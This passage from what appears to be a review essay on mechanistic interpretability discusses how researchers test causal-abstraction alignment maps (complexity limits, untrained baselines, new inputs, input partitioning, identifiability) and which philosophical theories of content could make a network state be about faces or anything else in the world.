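An analyst could judge alignment maps in the same two ways. A Pareto plot would show her the trade-off between complexity and errors, but not how much complexity to accept. Description length measures both in bits, which seems to settle the choice, but the result depends on the number of swaps. Suppose a rotation gives the predicted yes-or-no answer in 75% of swaps and a flexible map gives it in 99%. Correcting the mistakes takes about 0.81 bits per swap with the rotation and 0.08 with the flexible map. Over 10,000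 swaps, the flexible map saves about 7,300 bits, so its total description is shorter if the map itself takes less than 7,300 extra bits to describe. Over a million swaps, that limit rises to about 730,000 bits.

The verdict therefore depends on how many swaps the analyst ran and on her notation for the map, since a notation designed for rotations makes rotations short. Neither is a fact about how the network works. Simplicity is also an unreliable sign that a variable belongs to the network. The "onion" code in small recurrent networks is real but needs a non-linear map, while the map that connected gender to verbs was only slightly more complicated than a rotation.

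Penalties for complexity did poorly in one broad comparison. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* tests more than thirty measures on ten systems with well-understood explanations, and on deliberately broken versions of those explanations. Some of the measures combine fit to ordinary data with a penalty for complexity, one of which uses description length. Only causal measures reliably separated the valid explanations from the broken ones, and only when they included interventions on the parts of the system that an explanation leaves out. This is indirect evidence about alignment maps, because the penalties applied to the explanation, not the map.

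### The same search on an untrained network

An analyst can also repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights, using the same high-level model, the same kind of map and the same number of swaps. If the random network scores as well as the trained one, the score is not evidence of anything the network learned. Sutter and colleagues used this comparison to show that flexible maps can score well even on random networks.

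Other methods in interpretability need the same check. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that automatically written descriptions of a network's features can score well even on random structure. This can happen because someone who tests many hypotheses on high-dimensional data will find some that fit by chance. In 2009, neuroscientists illustrated the problem by scanning a dead salmon and finding "active" spots in its brain when they did not correct for the number of tests.

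The baseline's usefulness depends on the test inputs. Sutter and colleagues found that their flexible map separated the trained Pythia model from the untrained one only on entirely new names. An analyst who compared the two models only on familiar names might have wrongly concluded that the trained model had no such variable.

A clear difference between the trained network and one with random weights does not show that the trained network uses the variable either. A map that falsely links gender to the verb might fail on random weights and succeed on the trained model, because training creates the two directions the map joins. To catch this, the analyst has to keep the trained network and change the target, as Sutter and colleagues did when they made the carry distinction change answers by 3 or 7 instead of 10. This test is the closest equivalent of a control task for alignment maps.

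### Does the variable carry over to new inputs?

Geiger and colleagues would judge a mapping by whether it keeps working on inputs that the analyst did not use to find it. Suppose the analyst finds a variable that compares prices in dollars, and the network then receives a prompt with prices in pounds. The algorithm describes how the network handles this prompt only if the network itself computes the right value of the variable from the new prices. Geiger and colleagues expect this when the vehicles are "native" to how the network works, and think it unlikely when they are foreign to it.

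The map for the network that never compared two faces is foreign in this sense. It gives the right values for the four inputs coded with zeros and ones only because the analyst wrote those values into it, and it leaves most other hidden states unchanged. Suppose the first face has a slight smile, coded as 0.9, and the second is frowning, coded as 0. The hidden state is (0.9, 0), the map does not change it, and the analyst reads B = 0.9. This is close to the value for matching faces, although the faces do not match.

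Geiger and colleagues also give a reason to expect native algorithms to generalise. Researchers tend to propose short, general algorithms, and there is some evidence that people and neural networks also favour short descriptions when they learn. If so, a compact algorithm that fits the known inputs has a fair chance of being the one the network learned.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether causal variables help predict when a model will be right. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks and changed the inputs of each task in two ways that made the model less accurate. In one task, the model had to work out who received something, as in the sentences about Juana and Kristi. When the names came from another language, accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. In another, the model had to say whether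 a price lies between two others, and changing the currency format lowered accuracy from 96% to 91%.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses the unfamiliar prompt as the source of an interchange intervention. In the name task, the relevant variable records whether the answer is the first or second name mentioned. The experimenter copies this variable from the unfamiliar prompt into several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. If the model chose the first name in the unfamiliar prompt, it should now choose the first name in each familiar one. If it does so for most of the familiar prompts, it has probably computed the variable in its usual form, so the method predicts that the model's answer to the unfamiliar prompt is correct.

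Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the state at the last token. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Names, usual prompts | Names from another language | Prices, usual prompts | Prices in another format |
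|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.856 |
| Model's confidence | 0.935 | 0.767 | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.822 | 0.607 | 0.955 | 0.627 |

The probe was the best of the three on ordinary prices but the worst once the format changed. Counterfactual simulation scored highest in eight of the ten changed settings. A probe trained on the causal variable itself fell from 0.955 to 0.693 on prices, so it mattered that the experimenter tested the variable by intervening, not just that they found the right location.

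IIA and predictive accuracy generally rose together, but some states in early layers had a high IIA and still predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that these states reflect easy early steps, which the model computes whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Of two locations with a similar IIA, they would prefer the one that better predicts the model's mistakes.

This is good evidence that real causal variables are useful for prediction, but the study did not test whether false ones are useless. Huang and colleagues used high-level models that earlier research had supported, and searched for the variables with rotations. Generalisation to new sentences would not exclude parasite features, because the network detects gender and controls the verb in those sentences too, and only the link between the two comes from outside the network. Predicting mistakes may be a stricter test.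 If a model wrongly writes "are" after "the man", it has probably still registered the subject's gender correctly, so the supposed gender variable should be little help in predicting when the verb will be wrong.

New inputs can provide evidence against a label as well as a map, since properties that coincided on the old inputs may differ on the new ones. But the analyst has to decide which changes to the inputs leave the task the same. She expects the price comparison to stay the same when the currency symbol changes because she knows what the symbols mean.

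### Finding the inputs where a label holds

A low average can hide a variable that works perfectly for some inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for such inputs in four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate location for a high-level variable, for example with distributed alignment search.
3. Connect two inputs if swapping the variable gives the predicted output in both directions, then look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
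4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

They tried this on a small GPT-2 model they had trained to judge three conditions, X, Y and Z. The right answer is "true" if X and Y both hold or if Z holds. They deliberately started with a hypothesis that left out the intermediate steps, so its only variable was the final answer. A search found a location partway through the network where this variable had an IIA of about 78%.

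The inputs fell into two groups. In one, X and Y never both held, so the final answer was the value of Z. In the other, X and Y always both held. This suggests that the location stored only Z. For example, suppose X and Y hold in the source but Z does not, and none of them holds in the base. The source's answer is "true", so the hypothesis predicts "true" after the swap. If the swap transfers only Z, the network still answers "false".

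A calculation supports this reading. Each condition holds half the time, and we can assume the conditions are independent. When Z holds in the source, which is half of all swaps, the network answers "true" as predicted. Otherwise its answer depends on whether X and Y both hold in the base, while the prediction depends on whether they both hold in the source. In these cases, the answer and the prediction agree 62.5% of the time. The expected IIA is therefore 50% plus half of 62.5%, or about 81%, close to the measured 78%.

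The split also showed the researchers that their hypothesis was missing a variable for "X and Y". They added it and found a location where its IIA was nearly perfect. Testing the same variable at an earlier location split the inputs again, this time by whether X held. They concluded that the network combines X with Y and then brings in Z. A different algorithm, which computes "X or Z" and "Y or Z" and requires both, gives the same answers but does not fit these results.

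High scores within a group can be misleading. When X and Y both hold, the answer is always "true", so a swap that did nothing would also get a perfect score. The same problem affects a larger experiment, in which Li and colleagues looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language of a city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the language unchanged, so even a subspace with no effect on the answer would pass. The failures between groups are more informative because they show that the subspace does not hold "language" in general.

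The method can therefore narrow a label or suggest a better one. It does little to test the map, since a map flexible enough to pass every swap would put all the inputs in one group and leave nothing to diagnose. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs a task and a candidate hypothesis to start from. Researchers must then recognise what the inputs in each group have in common.

### When a label survives new coordinates

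Even if a variable passes all these tests, other variables may fit the evidence equally well. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which explanations they cannot tell apart using their evidence. These explanations form an equivalence class, and a quantity is identifiable if it is the same for every explanation in the class.

Suppose a program compresses recordings into two numbers and reconstructs the sound from them. A researcher labels the first number "speech" and the second "music". Someone else could reversibly mix the two numbers, then undo the mixing just before the reconstruction. The program would work exactly as well, but each number would now contain some speech and some music, so the program's performance gives no reason to prefer the original labels. The labels become stable only if further assumptions or data rule out such mixtures.

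A researcher cannot separate two things that always change together in the data. If every example that changes the sentiment of a text also changes its topic, the method may recover a single quantity that is neither sentiment nor topic. Examples that change only one of them would help, because they constrain the label as well as the map, but someone has to recognise which examples keep the topic the same.

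Joshi and colleagues also checked whether the wording of published claims matched the evidence. Of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. In a typical case, an intervention changes a behaviour, and the paper describes this as finding "the" circuit for it. The audit depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", so it shows that these claims may be overstated, not that half of the findings are wrong.

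Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, show which invertible changes of coordinates preserve every constructive abstraction when each concept has its own block of coordinates. The analyst can change the coordinates within a block in any invertible way, and can move coordinates to new positions if she keeps track of which block they came from. After any other invertible change, at least one high-level model built on those blocks is no longer a constructive abstraction.

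Two binary variables can illustrate the problem with mixing blocks. If we replace x1 and x2 with y1 = XOR(x1, x2) and y2 = x2, then setting x1 to 0 means making y1 equal to the current value of y2, rather than setting one variable to a fixed value. Reading x1 also requires both new variables. The circuit M\*, with its variables D1 and D2, has the same defect, because the experimenter also had to change D2 to "set B1 to 0".

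The result is reassuring for distributed alignment search, because two analysts can use different coordinates inside the same subspace and still agree about what it does. But Zaghw and colleagues assume that the blocks, the concepts and an exact abstraction are given. If an analyst wrongly labels a block that compares shapes "faces match", the label will still be wrong after any safe change of coordinates.

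Their experiment, which used artificial data with known causes, also started from labelled examples. They trained one reference network and ten others, and kept the four of the ten that reconstructed the data accurately. They then translated interventions from the reference network into those four with little loss of accuracy. To match blocks to concepts, they used examples whose concept values they already knew.

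### Variables that arrive without names

Researchers can also look for variables without first proposing an algorithm. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, assume that many units in a network influence one another through a small number of hidden factors. They also assume that each factor has "anchors": at least one unit that feeds into that factor alone, and at least one that depends on that factor alone. Given these assumptions and some standard ones about causal data, they prove that the pattern of connections is unique except for the order of the factors, and that the factors form a causal abstraction of the units.

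The values of the factors are much less certain, because an analyst can rename them as she could the values of B1 and B2, but over a continuous range. If each factor is a linear function of the units that feed into it and has an anchor that it alone influences, only the scale and the zero point remain arbitrary. If the rules that compute the factors and the rules that use them are both non-linear, any invertible function of the values fits the data equally well.

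Saulus and colleagues tested the method on five small networks trained to classify whether a number below a million is divisible by 6. They set it to find three factors in the networks' 96 hidden units. The method doesn't name the factors, so the researchers compared them with a list of concepts they had drawn up. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, the scores were 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility by 3, compared with at most 0.14 for irrelevant concepts such as divisibility by 7.

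The weak result for 3 is hard to interpret. Saulus and colleagues suggest that low agreement with a concept could mean that the network solves the problem another way, perhaps with a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. Even the success with 2 doesn't settle what to call the variable, since "is divisible by 2" and "has an even last digit" are true of exactly the same numbers.

The comparison with known concepts also needs a limit on how complex the function relating a factor to a concept can be. If a factor took a different value for every number below a million, some invertible function could put all the multiples of 7 on one side of zero and all other numbers on the other, and the factor would look like a record of divisibility by 7. The low scores for the irrelevant concepts show that the researchers' measure was not flexible enough to do this. But someone has to choose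 how flexible the measure should be, and the same problem arises with probes and alignment maps.

The safeguards exclude different errors and leave different decisions to the analyst:

| Safeguard | Error it excludes | What it leaves to the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on complexity | A map that does the computation itself | How much complexity to allow, and how to spot false links that need only a simple map |
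| Untrained network as a baseline | A high score that does not depend on anything the network learned | Which test inputs to use, and whether the trained network uses the variable |
| New inputs | A variable that works only on the inputs used to find it | Which changes leave the task the same |
| Input partitioning | Applying a label to all inputs when it fits only some | The first hypothesis, and what the inputs in each group have in common |
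| Block identifiability | Treating a harmless change of coordinates as a change of meaning, or a mixture of blocks as harmless | Which blocks to use and what each one stands for |
| Unsupervised discovery | Missing a variable because nobody thought of it | The number of factors, their names and the meaning of their values |

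## What would make a network state be about something in the world?

A variable can pass every safeguard and still have the wrong name. Calling it "same expression" makes a claim about faces as well as about a network. In philosophy, a theory of content explains what makes such a claim true. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of theory as an open question for interpretability research. A pattern of activations might get its content from the inputs that cause it, the outputs it leads to, the examples the network learned from, or its relations to other states.

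### Three criteria applied to B2

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts from three conditions that philosophers widely accept instead of choosing a theory. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the state could misrepresent the property. Harding turns each condition into an experiment. Geiger and colleagues apply the same conditions to B2, the judgement about the faces in the equality circuit.

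B2 carries the information about whether the expressions match. If each face smiles half the time, independently of the other, there is one bit of uncertainty about this, and B2's value removes all of it. In a trained network, Harding would look for a probe that predicts the property accurately on new inputs.

To test whether a network uses the information, the experimenter removes it and leaves the rest of the state alone. Replacing B2's value with the result of a coin toss lowers the circuit's accuracy from 100% to 50%. Harding adds that the answers must get worse in the expected way. If the experimenter removes the information that a subject is singular, a language model should give "is" and "are" similar probabilities. A switch from "is" to "was" would suggest that the intervention had damaged something else.

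Geiger and colleagues show that B2 can misrepresent by setting it to 0 when both faces are smiling, which makes the circuit's answer wrong as long as B1 is right. Harding's own test instead tries to correct a mistake that the system has already made. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has classed "waltzes" as a verb. If she changes the state so that probes classify the word as a noun, BERT should become more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

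This test needs the true value of the property for each input and a way of scoring the outputs, and neither is in the network. For B2, somebody has to look at the faces. Harding stipulates the task to avoid the question of how a network's states connect to the world, and notes that all the properties she discusses, such as part of speech, are arguably properties of language.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) drops the condition about misrepresentation. That condition is supposed to explain why systems fail, but an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. A visitor who always orients an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way will reliably get lost. A driver whose map is accurate only for the highways will do well if she stays on them.

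In the equality circuit, too, the answer is right if B1 and B2 are both wrong, because reversing both values doesn't change whether they are equal. Correcting B2 alone would then make the answer wrong, so Harding's test would not detect the mistake. Harding allows for this by saying that misrepresentation typically, though not always, makes performance worse.

These cases are a good reason not to use success and failure alone to judge whether a state misrepresents something. But they don't show that a state could represent something without being able to get it wrong. We can call the driver's map inaccurate only because it represents streets that aren't where it shows them.

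Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how she gets between any other two points in the city. Likewise, if a network's state is about facial expressions, it should help explain how the network solves more than one puzzle. A researcher could train a network both on the puzzle and on the simpler question of whether the two faces match, then check whether it uses the same state for both. This would be better evidence than a single task, but both experiments would work equally well if the numbers came from coins instead of faces. Yetman's own conditions don't settle whether the state is about faces or coins either, and they are presented without taking a position on whether language models represent features of text or of the wider world.

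### How a mistake can disappear

An analyst can always redefine a variable so that a mistake becomes part of its meaning. Suppose unit u4 in the hand-built network, which was built to respond when only the second face smiles, fails and always outputs zero. The network now treats this combination as a match and gives the wrong answer for 4 of the 16 inputs.

Geiger and colleagues point out that an imperfect network of this kind has an exact description too. The analyst replaces B2 with a variable B2\* that includes the exception:

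| Faces | u3 and u4 after the failure | B2 | B2\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both frown | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both smile | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first smiles | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second smiles | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the experimenter swaps u3 and u4 for all 256 combinations of base and source, the circuit with B2 predicts the output in 192 of them, an IIA of 75%. The circuit with B2\* predicts all 256, so the damaged network strictly implements only that circuit. But B2\* = 1 means that it is not the case that only the first face smiles, which is true of the pair the network got wrong, so the state is correct under this label. An analyst can call the state a mistake only by preferring the circuit that predicts the network less accurately.

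She could also accept that there was no mistake. *Conceptual Flux* takes this view of minds in general, which is the extreme position in the debate. It holds that no theory that explains content in purely natural terms leaves room for misrepresentation, and that what we call finding an error is really giving up one concept for another. On this view, repairing u4 would replace the concept B2\* with the concept B2. This is consistent, but it rules out saying that the damaged network misjudged two faces, which most people would want to say.

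Geiger and colleagues suggest that B2 may be preferable because it is simpler, but it is not simpler in the damaged network. A single threshold unit can compute B2\*, which is 1 exactly when x4 − x3 is zero or more, but no single threshold unit can compute XNOR.

Simplicity doesn't favor B2 over B2\* even when the exception is arbitrary. Suppose a network compares 100 photographs and gets one of the 10,000 ordered pairs wrong. Specifying that pair takes about 13 bits, whether the analyst writes the exception into the definition of B2\* or lists it as a mistake of B2. The two descriptions are equally long, and they agree about every other pair. She can save the bits by ignoring the exception, but then she has already decided that it doesn't matter.

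Another possible reason to prefer B2 is that a larger system corrects the exception. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, holds that a representation is about whatever the system's own error correction is likely to make it track better. On this view, when Buckner's three-year-old daughter called a tiger a big kitty, her concept was already about cats, because she would predictably learn to stop applying it to tigers. A frog that can't learn to stop snapping at pellets doesn't have this kind of content.

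On this account, the exception is an error if the damaged network belongs to a system that detects its wrong answers and adjusts the weights to prevent them. If nothing would ever correct the network, Buckner's theory gives no reason to prefer B2. Most networks that researchers analyse go uncorrected, at least during the analysis, because the researchers keep the weights frozen.

Further training with labelled answers may not be enough either. Buckner's theory concerns whole agents that notice when their own predictions fail, and Buckner says it would be circular if an outside oracle had to tell the system on each trial whether the right content was present. Labels for the puzzle are close to such an oracle, because someone has already decided which faces match. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, similarly requires that a mismatch count as a failure within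 the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement. Language models come closer to meeting this requirement during their initial training, when the next word of the text shows whether a prediction was wrong. But this training corrects predictions about text, which leaves open whether the states that improve are about anything else.

The most convincing reason to call the exception a mistake comes from the network's training. Training favours weights that reduce errors, so we can say that a state has the function of doing whatever made it useful during training. The damaged network could have reached its present condition in several ways:

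- **The unit failed after training.** The state became established because it separated matching faces from mismatched ones. The exception is a malfunction, so B2 is the better model.
- **The training data never included a pair in which only the second face smiles.** B2 and B2\* would have been equally useful, so the history doesn't favour either.
- **The person who labelled the data treated those pairs as matches.** The state does exactly what the training rewarded, so B2\* is the better model.

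The weights and the results of every swap could be the same in all these cases, so the analyst needs the training records to tell them apart.

### What different theories count as evidence

Geiger and colleagues derive the content of B2 from its causal role, an approach related to the conceptual role semantics that Ned Block defended in the 1980s. On such theories, a state's content depends on what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. Interchange interventions provide good evidence about roles inside a network. But as Harding points out, these inner roles may only establish that a state represents properties of the input. To explain how a state could be about something in the world, the theory needs either a second factor that determines reference or "long-armed" roles, which extend beyond the system to the objects around it. Block argued that the long-armed version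 turns into a two-factor theory.

Similar internal structure is not enough to make a network state about something in the world, for much the same reason Newman gave against Russell. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss theories on which a representation must mirror the structure of what it represents, as a map does, and accept that structure alone may leave open what a state refers to. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a related objection to the claim that AI models are converging on one picture of reality. They argue that two models may arrange their inputs in similar ways, but that this similarity does not show what either model represents.

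Fred Dretske's theory starts from the kind of information that smoke carries about fire. In an early version, a state carries the information that something is true only if the state makes it certain, and the state represents whatever it carried information about while the system was learning. To apply this theory to a network, an analyst needs to know how the network's states varied with the world during training.

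The damaged network shows why it matters how strong a connection we require. Suppose it had learned in its damaged condition, with all four pairs of faces equally common. When u3 and u4 are both zero, B2\* is certain to be 1. Three other claims each have a probability of two thirds: that the faces match, that the second face smiles, and that the first one frowns. Each of these three probabilities would be one half if we did not know the state of the units.

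If the theory requires certainty, the state represents B2\* and cannot have been wrong during learning. If a weaker connection is enough, the state can represent matching faces and sometimes be wrong, but it could equally well represent a smile on the second face. Buckner raises this dilemma against Dretske in general terms. It is a version of what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If a horse in poor light triggers the state that dogs usually trigger, we need a reason to say that the state means "dog" and not "dog, or horse in poor light".

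Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, reply that error is possible if a positive correlation is enough for content. They also describe conditions under which natural selection would lead an organism to a belief with the content "X" instead of "X or Y". This is a reasonable way to choose between the two contents, but it relies on the history of selection as well as the correlation.

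Selected function is central to the teleosemantic theories of Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea. Neander's example is a toad with perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving things. Toads with these states caught more flies, and on her view the states represent small, dark, moving things. Millikan puts more weight on what the parts that use a state need to succeed, which suggests that the toad's states represent food. In a network trained on photographs, a state might represent similar mouth shapes on Neander's view, because it detects those, or the same expression on Millikan's, because later layers need that to give the right answer.

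Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can play the part of natural selection, although training adjusts weights in the direction of lower error, whereas mutations are random. They also suggest that a model trained to predict text could acquire states with the function of tracking the world, because tracking the world helps it predict text. Harding adds a complication for modern language models, which go through several stages of training with different goals and then perform tasks that nobody trained them for. Saying what a state in such a model was selected for requires deciding which stage counts.

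People who use language may also pass its meaning on to machines. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a word refers to something because of the history connecting a community's use of the word to that thing. They imagine Luke, who first hears of the mathematician Peano in a single false sentence, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke can now use the name "Peano" to refer to Peano, although he knows almost nothing about him. A language model may likewise be able to refer to things it has never encountered. Cappelen and Dever defend a related view in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). On these views, the analyst needs evidence about how people used the words or codes on which the network depends.

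This theory applies most directly to the words a model writes. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish what words mean from the content of inner states with the example of someone who recites French sentences without knowing French. The sentences may have meaning even if nothing in the speaker's mind corresponds to it.

According to Wu's summary, Frances Egan regards the content of inner states as something that theorists posit, not as a feature that the states have independently of theorists. On this view, an analyst who says that B2 concerns faces is giving a gloss on a computation that the analyst could also describe without mentioning faces. The analyst can defend the gloss by showing that it helps explain how the network deals with its task, but there is no further fact to discover. Wu replies that we would still need to know what makes a system suitable for this sort of interpretation.

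### Three copies of one network

Imagine two networks with the same architecture and the same random starting weights. A researcher trains one on the puzzle with shapes and faces, using numbers that a program extracts from photographs. An engineer trains the other on readings from four valves in a factory, where 1 means open and 0 means closed. By coincidence, the two training sets contain the same numbers and correct answers in the same order, so the networks end up with identical weights. Every interchange intervention then has the same effect on both, so any alignment map that works for one works for the other.

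Now add a third copy that nobody trained. A faulty computer fills a file with random numbers, and they happen to be the weights of the other two networks. The philosopher Donald Davidson used a similar case, Swampman, in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates an exact duplicate of a human being. The theories give different verdicts on the state that corresponds to B2 = 1:

| Theory | Face network and valve network | Copy made by chance |
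|---|---|---|
| Causal role inside the network | Same content | Same content as the other two |
| Causal role that extends into the world | Different, if each is still connected to its own source | None about the world until someone connects it |
| Information carried during learning | Different | None, because it never learned |
| Selected function | Different | None at first |
| Reference inherited from people | Different, because people use the numbers differently | None until people start to use it |
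| Theorist's gloss | Different descriptions, if the theorist's purposes differ | Whatever a theorist has good reason to assign |

Since the networks have the same weights, any difference in content has to come from outside them. If content depends only on inner roles, the state can still represent sameness of the last two inputs, but it cannot be about faces in one network and valves in the other.

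The theories differ again if the engineer connects the face network to the valves. If content depends on present connections, the state is now about valves. If it depends on what the network learned from, the state is still about faces, and the network misrepresents its surroundings whenever it processes a reading. Every measurement inside the network is consistent with both descriptions.

Many people find it implausible that the copy made by chance would represent nothing, since it does everything the other two can do. Landau and Keren report Shea's answer to the same worry about Swampman, which is that a newly created duplicate has no settled content but can acquire some once it learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. The chance copy could also come to represent faces if someone connected it to a camera and trained it further. This reply is less help if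 the copy's weights are frozen, because the copy will never learn anything. Someone who thinks the frozen copy represents faces as soon as it is connected to the camera has to reject the learning requirement and accept a theory based on present connections.

Given these verdicts, "same expression" is best understood as a gloss for two networks in published experiments. Distributed alignment search first found the equality judgements in a network trained on random vectors, and no face affected its weights. Theories based on information or selected function therefore give its states no content about facial expressions, although they might allow content about whether two vectors are the same. The hand-built network was never trained. According to Landau and Keren, Shea's theory allows functions to come from design, but designing a network only to illustrate a circuit would not give it the function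 of recognising expressions.

The case for content about the world is stronger for language models, because people wrote most of the text they learned from and often used it to talk about real things. On the inherited-reference view, a model that writes "tea" can refer to tea. But this doesn't show that researchers have labeled any particular inner state correctly. A chain of use may connect the word to the drink while an inner state records only the order in which the drink was mentioned, as in Llama-3-70B.

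### Combining internal tests with outside labels

An analyst can use interventions to find out what role a state plays and take the meanings of the inputs from outside the network. This is consistent, and it amounts to a two-factor theory in which inner role and outside reference each contribute to the content. To claim that a state represents whether two faces match, she needs evidence for both:

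- The state plays the role of B2. She can support this with interchange interventions, a restricted alignment map and the other safeguards.
- The inputs x3 and x4 record facial expressions. She can support this by checking the photographs and the program that turns them into numbers.

The second kind of evidence can also be experimental. She could ask someone to smile and then frown in front of the camera, keep everything else the same, and check that x3 changes from 1 to 0. This is an intervention on the world, so it can distinguish faces from valves, which no intervention inside the network can do.

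Either part can fail on its own. If someone mixes up the columns of a data file so that x3 and x4 record shapes, the IIA is still 100% but the label "faces" is false. If the analyst pairs B2 with the wrong units, the inputs still record faces but the label is attached to the wrong state.

The combination becomes inconsistent if she offers the IIA as evidence that the state is about faces. Let F be the hypothesis that x3 and x4 record faces, V the hypothesis that they record valves, and R the results of all her swaps. By Bayes' rule,

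P(F | R) / P(V | R) = [P(R | F) / P(R | V)] × [P(F) / P(V)]

The left-hand side is the odds of faces against valves after she sees the results, and the last factor is the odds before the experiment. The middle factor compares how well the two hypotheses predict the results. If she holds the weights and the encoded inputs fixed, both hypotheses predict the same results, so this factor is 1 and the odds do not change, however high or low the score is. The results can still be evidence for "the last two inputs match" over "the third input is 1", since these predict different outputs.

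She can also use outside evidence to choose between alignment maps or high-level models. For example, she might reject a map because it gives a state a role that training never rewarded. Geiger and colleagues point out that using an independent theory of content in this way goes beyond a purely interventionist account of explanation, which covers only what would happen if we changed something. This is legitimate, but she then has to defend the theory of content as well as her experiments.

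This matters most for the damaged network. If she chooses between models by best fit, she should choose B2\*, and the exception is not an error. If she chooses by training history, she can use that history to justify choosing B2 despite its lower IIA and calling the exception an error. She needs to settle on a standard before she examines the failures. Otherwise she could call every swap that went against her prediction an error by the network, and no result would count against her label.
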